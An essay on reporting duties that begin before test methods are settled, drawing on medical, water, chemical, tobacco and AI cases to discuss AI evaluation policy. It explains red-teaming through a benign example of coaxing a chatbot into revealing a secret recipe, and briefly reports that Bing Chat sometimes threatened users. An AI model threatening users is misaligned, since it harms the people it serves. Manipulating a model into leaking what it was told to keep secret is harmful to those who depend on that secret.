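# Mandatory test reporting before the test method is settled: past cases and what they imply for AI evaluations

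## What a test protocol settles and how a reporting duty can come before it

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give test or measurement results to a regulator or to the public. Car makers have such duties for fuel consumption, hospitals for infections, water companies for contaminants and, more recently, AI developers for tests of whether their models could help someone do serious harm. A test protocol is an agreed set of instructions for what to test, under what conditions, how to score it and how to state the result.

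A reporting duty often starts before there is a common test protocol. A legislature sets a date for reporting, and the date arrives while laboratories are still arguing about how to run the test. The interim period is the time between the start of the duty and the adoption of a common protocol, and the first reports are the results that firms file during it. Two firms can obey the law in that period, test honestly, and still file numbers that nobody can compare.

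### The choices inside one measurement

Blood pressure measurement is a useful illustration of what a protocol does because it seems not to need one. A machine inflates a cuff around the arm and displays two numbers in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The upper number is systolic pressure, the peak as the heart beats, and the lower is diastolic pressure, the lowest pressure between beats.

A protocol has to settle which quantity the result stands for. A doctor usually wants to know a patient's blood pressure over months of ordinary life, but the cuff measures it for half a minute in a clinic, where the patient may be nervous. The protocol also has to fix the item tested, which here means specifying the patient, the arm, and whether the reading is taken before or after the morning tablet.

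Measurement conditions cause more trouble than either. In *Arm Position and Blood Pressure Readings*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) varied only the position of the arm. McKnight's Senior Living reported that they took three readings from 133 adults in Baltimore in each of three positions: on a desk, in the lap and hanging at the side. They also measured again at the desk to account for natural variation in blood pressure. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine (2024), resting the arm in the lap overstated systolic pressure by nearly 4 mmHg, and letting it hang overstated it by 6.5. A person who reads 126 at the desk would therefore read 132 or 133 with the arm hanging, which is above the US guideline threshold of 130 for high blood pressure. *A Survey on Blood Pressure Measurement Technologies* notes that crossed legs also raise the reading, and *The impact of sphygmomanometer placement and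 cuff placement on blood pressure measurements* adds that the width and tightness of the cuff and the length of the rest beforehand affect it.

The result also depends on the number of attempts and which of them count. Suppose three consecutive readings are 138, 131 and 128. A clinic that keeps the first records 138, one that averages them records 132, and one that keeps the last records 128, the only result of the three below the cutoff. Scoring covers both this rule and how the raw signal becomes a number. A clinician using a mercury gauge listens for sounds in the artery, while an automatic machine detects pulse waves. The clinic must also decide how to state the result ("132" alone, or "132 over 84, seated, arm supported, mean of three") and who may run the test, whether a trained nurse, the patient at home or anyone using a pharmacy kiosk.

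None of these choices is difficult, but someone has to make them, and two clinics that choose differently will disagree about some patients even though neither has made a mistake.

### Validation, repeatability and reproducibility

A complete protocol can still be a bad one. Validation means showing that a test measures what it is meant to measure and gives consistent results. Researchers can check a blood pressure cuff against a direct reading from inside the artery, which is too invasive for everyday use.

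Consistency has two parts. Repeatability is agreement between repeated results within one laboratory. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* specifies the same procedure, operators, equipment and place, over a short time. Reproducibility is agreement between different laboratories with their own staff and instruments. Statisticians have formulas for both. A test often has good repeatability but poor reproducibility. For example, a laboratory that always measures blood pressure with the patient's arm hanging may get consistent results that differ from those of laboratories that support the arm.

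A test can also give consistent results while measuring the wrong thing. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a programme in which water systems measure contaminants that no federal limit yet covers. In one round, the systems tested for chlorpyrifos, a neurotoxic insecticide, and found little of it. Chlorination, a common treatment for drinking water, turns chlorpyrifos into chlorpyrifos oxon, so tap water is more likely to contain the oxon. Repeating the test for chlorpyrifos would not have revealed this problem. EPA's *Revisions to Establish the Sixth Unregulated Contaminant Monitoring Rule (UCMR 6)* (2026) proposes measuring the oxon instead.

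### The same choices in tests of AI models

Four terms from AI testing matter here, and harmless examples are enough to explain them.

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it behave harmfully. For example, if a bakery's chatbot has been told to keep a cake recipe secret, a red-teamer might pose as the owner, ask for the recipe as a poem, or ask only for the shopping list.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A common format is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which testers hide a "flag", which can be a meaningless word, in a practice computer system and the model has to find it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this format.

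Elicitation is everything testers do to draw out a model's best performance, including the prompts and tools they give it and the number of attempts and amount of computation they allow. If the task is a long sum, giving the model a calculator, a worked example and five tries is stronger elicitation than giving it the sum alone.

A model report, also called a system card or model card, is a developer's published account of a model's testing. A report on a translation model might state that three bilingual reviewers graded 200 translated recipes, give the average grade, and list the recurring mistakes.

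Every choice in the blood pressure reading has a counterpart in the hidden-word exercise. The test may be meant to measure skill at this puzzle or the ability to break into a real network. The item tested may be the product that customers will use or a version without its safeguards, which the AI Security Institute wants so that it can find the full extent of a model's abilities. The conditions include the software tools around the model. Scoring may be all or nothing, or may give partial credit for milestones. The result may be reported alone or compared with a human baseline, in which case it matters whether the humans had internet access and how long they had. The tester may be the developer or an outsider.

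The number of attempts can affect the result far more than the other choices in the protocol. If a model finds the word on 20% of its tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Two developers with equally able models could accurately report 20% and 89% if one scored single tries and the other counted any success in ten.

Repeatability is also weak. Expert red-teaming takes so much human effort that the institute usually ran each scenario only once, and a single run can't show how much results would vary. Before it was renamed in February 2025, the institute judged the science "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. Legislators and officials did not wait for the science to mature. The 2023 US executive order on AI, for example, already called for red-teaming results.

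### Why the duty comes first

Scandal is one reason a reporting duty can come before the test protocol is settled. In 2021 a congressional subcommittee reported significant levels of arsenic, lead, cadmium and mercury in baby food, and Haynes Boone's *New California Law on Baby Food Testing and Disclosures* traces a California statute to that report. The statute became law in October 2023. It required manufacturers to test each product at least monthly from 2024 and publish results from 2025 (Neltner and Roedner Sutter, Environmental Defense Fund, 2023). The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not finished setting its action levels, the concentrations at which it may step in.

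Sometimes a statutory deadline arrives before preparations are complete. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 introduced new testing and certification duties for children's products, many of which were due to start on February 10, 2009. The day before, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a one-year stay of enforcement. A stay like this is a form of enforcement discretion, meaning a regulator's announced choice not to enforce part of a legal duty. The CPSC did so partly to allow time to issue guidance on "when testing is required and how it is to be conducted".

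The third, more deliberate motive is the hope that a reporting duty will lead to the development of a test method. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, argues that mandatory independent evaluations of AI would create an incentive for stronger evaluation systems. It also notes the usual objection that there is a "dearth of standards" to evaluate against.

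California's law on microplastics, tiny plastic particles, is decent evidence that a reporting duty can lead to a standard test method. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1422* (2018) committed the state to four years of testing drinking water when no standard method existed. Three years later, the State Water Board (2021) announced the first standardised methods in the world. However, the statute required a named agency to adopt a method and set the same deadline for the testing requirements, so water systems did not have to start filing results by methods they chose themselves. Imposing a reporting duty on firms without assigning anyone to write the protocol would be much riskier.

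### Four different gaps

People tend to say "there is no standard" about several different problems. The California statute lists them as separate tasks: adopt a definition, adopt a method, accredit laboratories, and consider a guidance level to help consumers interpret the results.

Without a definition, nobody has settled how small "micro" is or whether a fibre with a plastic coating counts. Research informs these choices, but someone with authority has to make them. The board sent a draft to outside experts, took public comments and adopted its definition on June 16, 2020, two weeks before the deadline.

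Developing a missing method takes laboratory work, which is slower and harder to schedule. The State Water Board's *Microplastics* page describes a comparison among 22 laboratories in six countries. Each received a blank and three samples of water containing known amounts of plastic, along with hair, natural fibres and bits of shell that an analyst might mistake for plastic. The laboratories did well on particles above 20 micrometres with one technique and above 50 with the other. The written methods appeared in late September 2021, about twelve weeks after the statutory date. The first phase of monitoring covers only particles above those same sizes, according to WaterWorld's *Calif. approves world's first microplastics testing requirements for drinking water*, so in practice the duty applies only to particles that the methods can measure well.

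Regulators can disagree about whether an adequate test method exists. In November 2025 the governors of seven states petitioned for microplastics to be added to the federal monitoring list. EPA left them out of its 2026 proposal because, it said, no validated EPA or consensus method had the necessary quality control data, accuracy and precision, and nobody could develop one by the statutory deadline in December. California already had two methods, nearly five years old, that were good enough for a state programme but evidently did not meet the federal standard. *EPA punts on microplastics in tap water monitoring rule* (Willson, 2026) reported that the next federal rule would come in 2031. California's programme has also been slow, and its first-phase results were still not public in April 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *EPA Includes Microplastics on Draft Sixth Contaminant Candidate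 List* (2026).

A shortage of laboratory capacity is a separate problem, in which the method exists but too few people can run it. Time, money and accreditation fix this, and a law can provide for the wait. Under the children's products statute, third-party testing applies only to goods made more than 90 days after CPSC publishes laboratory accreditation requirements (CPSC, *Notice of Commission Action on the Stay of Enforcement*, 2009). At the end of 2009, the wait continued for baby walkers, bath seats and children's bicycles, among other products (Occupational Health & Safety, *CPSC Extends the Stay of Enforcement for Many Children's Products*, 2009).

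The last gap is a missing pass mark, where laboratories can produce a sound number but nobody has decided what number is acceptable. Setting a pass mark takes evidence about harm and a judgement about how much harm to tolerate, and better instruments will not help. A law can also do without a binding mark. National Law Review's *California Law Requires Heavy Metals Testing and Disclosure for Baby Foods* points out that in California, baby food above an FDA action level may stay on sale so long as the maker discloses the results. In the children's products case, by contrast, the lead limit (600 parts per million when the stay began) still applied while much of the testing duty did not, so a maker of handmade toys had to meet a limit without having to test for it. The CPSC conceded, when discussing resellers, that it is hard to know whether a product complies without a test.

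Confusing a missing test technology with a shortage of laboratory capacity leads to the wrong remedy. When Maine required companies to report PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, in their products, the clothing retailer L.L. Bean told The Maine Monitor that the technology to identify the exact chemicals was not yet available and that the few laboratories were overwhelmed. It planned to ask for an extension. More time lets laboratories work through a backlog, but it helps with a missing technology only if someone uses that time to develop it.

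AI testing has more than one of these gaps. The AI Security Institute described unsolved problems in test methods, such as how fully testers can draw out a model's abilities. It also said that it had only begun to identify capability thresholds, which are the closest thing the field has to a pass mark.

### The five stages and the choice of cases

The history of a reporting duty has five stages. First, a legislature or agency imposes the duty. Firms then file their first reports using whatever methods they have. Next, someone, usually a regulator or a standards body, settles on a common method. Practice may then freeze, meaning that firms and regulators keep using that method after it has stopped measuring what matters. The last stage is revision, which repairs or replaces the method.

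Fixing a test method can take only a modest change. In an earlier round of federal monitoring, laboratories tested for 1,2,3-trichloropropane, a solvent and likely carcinogen, with a method that could not report levels below 0.03 micrograms per litre. That limit was well above the level of health concern, so failing to detect the chemical was weak evidence of safety. The limit was also part of the reason EPA twice put off deciding whether to regulate the chemical. The agency has since adjusted the method to report levels as low as 0.009 micrograms per litre.

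Real cases don't always follow this sequence. California's microplastics programme had its common method before its first reports, and much of the children's products law stalled at the duty stage. The cases below include tobacco, chemicals in products, hospital infections, cannabis, hiring software and cars. Each was chosen because good documents survive for at least one stage, though some cases show only one or two stages.

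These cases are a skewed sample, because a gap between duty and method that caused trouble is documented in stays of enforcement, lawsuits, petitions and angry public comments. Few records remain of a duty for which the laboratories agreed on a method within a few months without dispute. The cases can therefore show how an early duty goes wrong and what people did about it, but not how often early duties go wrong.

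## Deciding whether to require reports before a method exists

A legislature that wants test results but has no agreed test can require reports anyway and let firms use whatever methods they have, or it can have someone finish the method first. In AI policy, people argued about this choice most openly over California's SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps against any such danger they found. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

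### The argument for requiring reports now

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how developers go about their work. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is an example of the first and requiring a nutrition label is an example of the second. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because that is how people outside the company learn about the product, as they do from a nutrition label. Waiting for evidence before acting, they write, "can paradoxically make it harder to gather the information we need".

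They reason that firms hold much of the evidence and have little to gain from releasing it. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. In other cases nobody writes the evidence down. Casper and his co-authors quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a design flaw, an opposing lawyer may one day show that email to a jury. If a legislature waits for firms to volunteer proof of danger, the firms may have no such documents because their lawyers told them not to create any.

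Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, put the argument more bluntly. He wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that if lawmakers insist on completely clear standards first, the result will be "to never enact any legislation at all". The bill referred to industry best practice and to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, so the duty could become more exact as the guidance did. Wiener also pointed out that the largest developers had already promised to run such tests, first to the White House and then at an international summit in Seoul. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

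Casper and his co-authors answer the complaint about burden by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly committed to risk assessments anyway. Senator Wiener's office later defended a successor bill, SB 53, on similar grounds, saying that it would turn voluntary commitments into law and create "a level playing field". This argument has some merit, because a developer that publishes an embarrassing result on its own puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that publish nothing. But the answer to the complaint about burden only works where firms are already testing. It is much weaker where each firm would have to buy a new and expensive test to have something to report.

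### The argument for waiting

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that "the science surrounding AI safety is still in its infancy" and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". Her most specific objection was that the bill based its liability provisions on guidance that did not exist, when developers did not yet have the standardised evaluations they would need to confirm with confidence that a model could cause a "critical harm". Wiener replied that NIST had recently issued a detailed draft, which is better than nothing, though a company facing a lawsuit would want finished guidance.

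This objection is serious because, when a result can lead to a penalty, an unsound test both clears dangerous products and punishes firms for measurement noise. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), writing to the speaker of the State Assembly twelve days later, added that AI safety researchers disagreed about scope, taxonomies and definitions. If so, the field lacked agreement on what to measure as well as how to measure it. OpenAI also opposed the bill and said it shared Lofgren's concerns, quoting her on California's technology economy.

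Casper and his co-authors suspect that calls for more evidence are often a way of stalling. They print a passage from another letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress next to a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, with the subjects blacked out, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also report that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. That is a good reason to check who is asking for delay, but it isn't evidence about whether the tests were any good. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had no product to protect, had also called the science too nascent to certify a system as safe.

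The two camps disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted the legislature to reject SB 1047, but they praised one of its August amendments, a public reporting requirement, as "a positive change that would enhance transparency into frontier AI systems". The evidence-based policy article that Casper and his co-authors criticise calls for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy". So people who thought the tests were immature could still want to see the results, even though they objected to attaching heavy legal consequences to them.

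Disclosure and consequences are hard to separate. Casper and his co-authors list fifteen measures they consider process regulation, and one of them would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its peers. If a court can use a report against the company that filed it, the report does more than inform the public as a nutrition label would. They reply to such worries that any later rules or liability would come from people acting on what the reports revealed, which is the purpose of evidence. That reply is fair if the reports are accurate, but Lofgren's objection applies again if the tests are poor.

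### Thirteen years of waiting for validated tests

The US Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program is probably the best-documented case of a legislature requiring a validated test method before requiring reports. Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that mimic, block or otherwise disturb hormones. In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress told EPA to develop a screening programme within two years, using "appropriate validated test systems". By 1999, EPA was to test all pesticides used on food, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Despite 1996 Law, EPA Still Hasn't Tested Pesticides For Hormone Impacts*. A pesticide maker had nothing to report under the programme until EPA sent it a test order, which names the tests to run and requires the maker to submit the results.

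EPA sent its first test orders in October 2009, thirteen years after the law and ten years after the deadline.

Much of that delay probably came from how much there was to validate. The law required EPA to look for effects like those of estrogen and let the agency add other hormonal effects. In 1998 an advisory committee recommended that the programme also cover androgens and thyroid hormones, wildlife, and chemicals other than pesticides, and EPA agreed. The programme's potential scope grew to about 10,000 chemicals, and its first tier of screening became a set of 11 tests, some on live animals. Each test needed its own written procedure and validation. Each recommendation was sensible by itself, but together they made an already demanding job impossible to finish in two years.

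Lawsuits did little to speed up EPA's endocrine disruptor screening. EPA settled one by committing to new deadlines, and a court dismissed another, from 2005, because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, according to Environmental Health News. Fourteen years after the law passed, EPA had not determined whether any chemical was even a potential endocrine disruptor, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (2011).

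The latest official review is the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021). By then EPA had ordered and received first-tier tests on 52 chemicals, equal to about 4% of the 1,315 pesticides registered in 2020. EPA warns that a positive first-tier result shows only a potential to interfere with hormones. A second tier of tests is needed to find out whether a chemical does harm, and at what dose. In 2015 the agency recommended second-tier testing for 18 of the 52. Six years later it had ordered human health studies on two of them, had not received the data, and had ordered no wildlife studies. It had also published a second list of 109 chemicals but had issued no test orders for them, although Congress wanted 25 a year.

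The demand for validated tests explains much of the delay up to 2009, but the inspector general attributes the later stall to management. Staff said that earlier leaders had given the programme little support, and one reported being told to treat it as if it had lost its funding, although Congress still funded it. In 2021 it had $7.5 million and about four full-time staff. The public had some protection in the meantime, since between 1999 and 2009 EPA used its ordinary reviews to regulate 79 of 1,095 pesticides on the basis of endocrine effects.

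But the design of the law made the stall easy. A company's duty began only when EPA sent an order, so EPA could suspend the duty by sending no orders, without announcing anything or changing any rule. The number of registered pesticides rose by 48% between 1999 and 2020. The inspector general suggested that EPA consider making the first-tier tests a standard part of every application to register a pesticide, so that companies would owe the data whether or not EPA sent an order.

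Validating the tests didn't settle how to interpret the results, either. EPA published guidance on weighing the evidence in 2011 and applied it in 2015. Managers later re-examined the data using a different approach, which had not been through public comment or scientific review. They applied it to the 17 pesticides that the agency's scientists had flagged for wildlife testing, but not to the other 35, and concluded in a draft that none of the 17 needed further wildlife studies. The inspector general said this could look biased.

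The tests had taken thirteen years to prepare, but in 2012, about three years after the first orders, the agency began moving the programme away from them and towards computer models and automated cell-level tests. These are faster and cheaper and use fewer animals.

### California's separate dates

California's law on microplastics in drinking water also put the method first, and the state had a method in three years. The state met the deadline for defining microplastics, which was a year before the deadline for the method, and was about twelve weeks late with the method. The rules for testing and public reporting were due with the method in July 2021, but the State Water Board didn't take up the handbook containing them until September 7, 2022, fourteen months after the deadline.

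Statutory deadlines can't fully explain California's speed, because Congress gave EPA deadlines too. The narrower scope of California's task probably mattered more. California wanted to count one class of particle in one fairly clean liquid, and a single comparison among laboratories could show how well the methods worked. The separate date for the definition also helped, because the board had to decide what counted as a microplastic before the method was due.

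Meeting the deadline for defining microplastics, however, left California with a definition that includes particles that its accredited methods still do not cover. CASA's *State Water Board Adopts Definition of Microplastics*, from the state's association of wastewater agencies, recounts that the proposal changed in the last days before the vote to include particles ten times smaller than the original draft did. Laboratories can detect these particles only with different and more expensive instruments. Staff had explained at an April workshop why they had left them out. The California Ocean Protection Council (2026) calls the gap in the methods a problem because smaller particles are typically more harmful, as they can move between organs.

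Seven and a half years after the law passed, the monitoring had produced no public results. The Water Education Foundation reported a plan to begin in late 2023. In *Microplastics and Drinking Water*, San Francisco's water utility (SFPUC) said it expected to start by 2026, once the state had finalised a sampling protocol and accredited laboratories were available. Each sample costs about $2,000 to analyse and takes a lot of labour. The preparatory work has been useful beyond drinking water. The California Ocean Protection Council's *Statewide Plastics Monitoring Strategy & Planning Framework* (2026) reuses the drinking-water definition for the wider environment, and the state has run similar laboratory comparisons for wastewater, sediment and animal tissue.

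An immediate reporting duty would probably not have done better. From 2019, water systems would have filed counts made by methods of their own choosing, with different size cutoffs and different ways of telling plastic from cotton, and customers would have compared the numbers anyway. Maine took that kind of risk when its PFAS law required reporting before laboratories were ready to do the testing. Waiting also did California less harm than it might have, because a university or a state agency can collect a tap water sample whenever it likes. But California can fairly regret the time it has lost since 2021, when it already had a method and still lacked a sampling protocol and enough accredited laboratories.

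### The European Union postpones its high-risk rules

The EU tried to set requirements while the methods for showing compliance were still being developed. Its AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, set requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment, education or critical infrastructure. Most of these were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They cover much more than reporting, but they include documentation and robustness, so a company needs an accepted way to show that its system meets them. European standards bodies were supposed to write standards for this before the requirements applied. Companies can use a standard to demonstrate compliance once the European Commission accepts it for this purpose.

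The standards were late. On July 10, 2026, about three weeks before the original start date, Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, reported the status of each one in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The standard for quality management had passed its final vote and was awaiting publication. Those for risk management, cybersecurity, logging and taxonomy were still out for public comment, and those for bias and data quality would not reach that stage until September. After publication, the Commission would still have to accept each standard.

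By then the EU had already decided to move the date. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed that November, listed the lack of harmonised standards among the problems threatening the rules, along with delays in naming national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance. It proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, explains that a transition period would have begun once these were in place, and that the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems by December 2, 2027 at the latest.

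Parliament and the member state governments dropped the link but kept the backstop dates as fixed deadlines. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists them as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that late standards and late national arrangements had together made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, nine days before the old deadline.

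A start date tied to the standards would have spared companies from complying without them. But nobody could have planned around it, and companies with experts on the standards committees would have had some influence over when their own duties began. A fixed date allows planning, but it could again arrive before the standards.

Supporters stressed predictability. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister who spoke for the Council, said that the law provided "greater legal certainty". The Commission estimated that its whole package, including the delay, could save between €297 million and €433 million. Critics were angrier about the package than about the delay. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, called the Commission's proposals a major rollback of digital protections. The Commission published no impact assessment, on the grounds that there were no policy options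 it could meaningfully compare. That is hard to accept, because lawmakers later rejected its preferred option, the conditional start, in favour of another.

The EU could also have kept the requirement that companies record which tests they ran and what happened, since they can do that without a standard. It postponed this requirement along with the one to show that a system is robust enough, which does need a standard. The EU left its separate duties for general-purpose AI models in place, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026 as planned.

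### When each choice does better

The most important factor is what happens to a firm that reports a bad number. The legislature should wait for a validated method, as Lofgren argued, if the result can lead to a fine, a ban or a lost lawsuit. If the result only informs people, a rough number with a description of how the firm got it is usually better than no report.

The case for requiring reports early is stronger when outsiders can't get the information another way. Only the developer can test an unreleased model or explain what went wrong inside Bing Chat, whereas anyone can sample tap water, so delay does far more harm in AI than it did in California. Reporting also adds little cost for large AI developers because they already run tests. A sound method needs to come first when a requirement would force firms to start paying $2,000 a sample or to begin animal studies.

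Another argument for early reports on AI is that the models being tested change quickly. California waited three years for a method, which was short compared with the other cases, and water remained essentially the same during that time. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a legislature that waits three years for a method may get one designed for models that nobody uses any more.

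Waiting for a method before requiring reports works best when the task is narrow, one body has to deliver each piece by its own deadline, and the duty to report starts on a fixed date even if that body does nothing. The endocrine programme had a vast scope, and its duty depended on the agency acting first. The EU set a fixed date and then moved it, so such a date holds only if the legislature keeps it. If reports are required before a method exists, somebody needs to be responsible for turning the first ones into a common protocol.

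A legislature can also require firms to disclose their tests immediately but penalize them for their scores only after the test method has been validated. For SB 1047, that would have meant keeping the public reporting that Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed and delaying the liability that depended on guidance still in draft.

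## Wording the duty for the period before a protocol

A legislature that requires reports before there is an agreed test still has to specify what firms must do in the meantime. US lawmakers and regulators have tried at least three approaches. The 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report whatever tests they had run. The FDA told tobacco companies to report the chemicals that laboratories could readily measure. Maine gave companies more time to report the PFAS in their products, and then let them report something easier. Firms respond to the wording, so it helps to ask what the easiest way to comply with each version would be.

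### Reporting whatever a firm has run

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on October 30, 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Companies had to describe how they trained such models and protected them from theft, and hand over red-teaming results.

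Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) of the order based the red-teaming on guidance from NIST. NIST had 270 days to write that guidance and Commerce had only 90 to impose the duty, so the order left a gap of about six months even if both met their deadlines. During that gap, companies owed "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" in four areas: help for non-state groups seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Companies also had to describe the safety measures they had taken.

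This wording has advantages. The duty could start at once, it cost companies little, and it did not make anyone pay for a test that might turn out to be worthless. It could also have shown officials which methods developers were using, which is useful to anyone writing a common method.

The trouble comes from the words "any" and "has conducted". Suppose a developer spends three months on biological tests and finds that its model gives worrying help on four tasks out of 60. A competitor with an equally able model runs no biological tests. Both can comply in full, the first by reporting four worrying results and the second by reporting no biological results. The first company will then face difficult questions. A firm that tests less has less to report, and firms are most tempted to test less where they expect a bad result.

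A firm can also test lightly. The order defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" and set no minimum for the testers' expertise, the number of attempts or the amount of computing used. Two contractors working for an afternoon could meet that definition. The order counted a model as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards, but the red-teaming clause did not specify whether to test the model with or without those safeguards.

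Officials also hadn't settled which models the duty should cover, but for this the order set a provisional threshold. Until Commerce chose its own conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The drafters could have named a provisional test in the same way. They had some reason not to, since a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe, which is worse than a threshold that covers too many or too few companies.

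Commerce issued its first mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the duty permanent (Federal Register, 2024). A company that was training a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, or planned to within six months, would notify the bureau every quarter and then have 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or computing clusters. It estimated that the work would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

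The proposed regulation kept the order's requirement to report red-teaming results but dropped the reference to NIST guidance and named no other method. It would have turned a stopgap into the ordinary rule. The bureau welcomed comments on any part of the proposal, particularly the reporting schedule, the safe storage of the information and the thresholds. It did not specifically ask for comments on how companies should test.

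Even so, the proposal gave officials a way to limit the damage. The bureau's questions had to cover red-teaming but could go further, so an official could have asked which tests a company had skipped and how many attempts it had allowed. Companies would have had seven days to answer requests for clarification. The power to ask such questions makes a duty to "report whatever you have run" much safer, provided the official knows enough to ask them.

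The proposal also contained a good rule that the bureau applied only to training and computing clusters. A company that had filed a notification and then had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters. A similar rule for tests would require a company that had run no biological tests to say so. This would add one sentence to a report and remove much of the advantage of not testing.

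President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. This removed the instruction behind Commerce's rule, which had not been finalised. The order's planned change from whatever tests companies had run to tests based on NIST guidance never took place. California's SB 53 and an executive order of June 2026 have since addressed the subject.

The survey answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer tested less because of the wording. The incentive to test less was probably weak in 2024, since a bad result went only to the government and carried no set penalty, and the largest developers had already publicly promised to run such tests. The wording suited companies that would have tested anyway, but it would suit them less if a bad result could delay a product or be used in court.

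### Reporting what laboratories can measure now

Congress gave tobacco companies much less discretion. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, signed on June 22, 2009, required manufacturers and importers to report, starting three years later, how much of each harmful or potentially harmful chemical was in every product and its smoke. The FDA had to decide which chemicals counted. The duty applied to every subbrand. The FDA's 2012 draft guidance, *Reporting Harmful and Potentially Harmful Constituents in Tobacco Products and Tobacco Smoke*, uses the example of an imaginary brand, Acme, whose maker has to report separately on "Acme 100s" and "Acme Kings".

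Congress also planned for a test protocol. Section 915 of the amended Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required the FDA to issue regulations on testing and reporting, which companies would then have to follow. FDA's *Section 915 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* gives the statutory deadline as 36 months after enactment, or June 2012, while the draft guidance gives April 1, 2013. With either deadline, the interim period would have lasted less than a year.

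The FDA settled its list of chemicals late, 80 days before the first reports were due. It proposed 96 chemicals in August 2011 and published the final list of 93 on April 3, 2012. *Testing & Reporting Harmful and Potentially Harmful Constituents (HPHCs) in Tobacco Products* (Holman, 2013), a set of slides by the FDA's director of product science, explains why three were removed. The evidence for them dated from 1960, and a contract laboratory could neither repeat the old result nor find the chemicals in the smoke of current products.

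The agency's solution was a short list of 20 chemicals. Using its enforcement discretion, it announced that it did not intend to enforce the duty to report all 93 against companies that reported the chemicals on the short list. The list varied by product, with 18 chemicals for cigarette smoke, nine for smokeless tobacco, and six for roll-your-own tobacco and the tobacco inside cigarettes. Large manufacturers got three extra months to report on products already on sale, and those with fewer than 350 employees got six.

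The FDA chose chemicals with well-established and widely available test methods. It also wanted the list to cover several chemical classes and to be short enough for companies to start quickly. The main difficulty was mostly a shortage of laboratory capacity, not a complete absence of methods. The notice that established the full list (Federal Register, 2012) refers to confirmation that a method existed for measuring each chemical identified. The FDA said it was worried that many manufacturers had no laboratory of their own. They would all turn to contract laboratories at once, and some of those laboratories could not yet test for everything.

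The condition is the best part of the design because it gave companies a strong reason to file all 20 figures. The full legal duty still applied, and Holman warned in slides that a company that departed from the short list would owe the entire list. An AI developer could shorten its report by declining to run biological tests, but a cigarette maker can't do the same by declining to measure benzene.

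But the short list gives companies no reason to measure anything else. Lead and hydrogen cyanide, for example, are on the long list but not the short one. Because these reports leave out lead, a manufacturer would get no credit in them for reducing the lead in its smoke and would not have to explain an increase.

### Two smoking machines

The FDA required companies to report quantities but did not require a particular method for obtaining them. According to Holman's slides, the agency issued recommendations but no testing requirements. This mattered a lot for cigarettes because the amount of a chemical in the smoke depends on how someone smokes.

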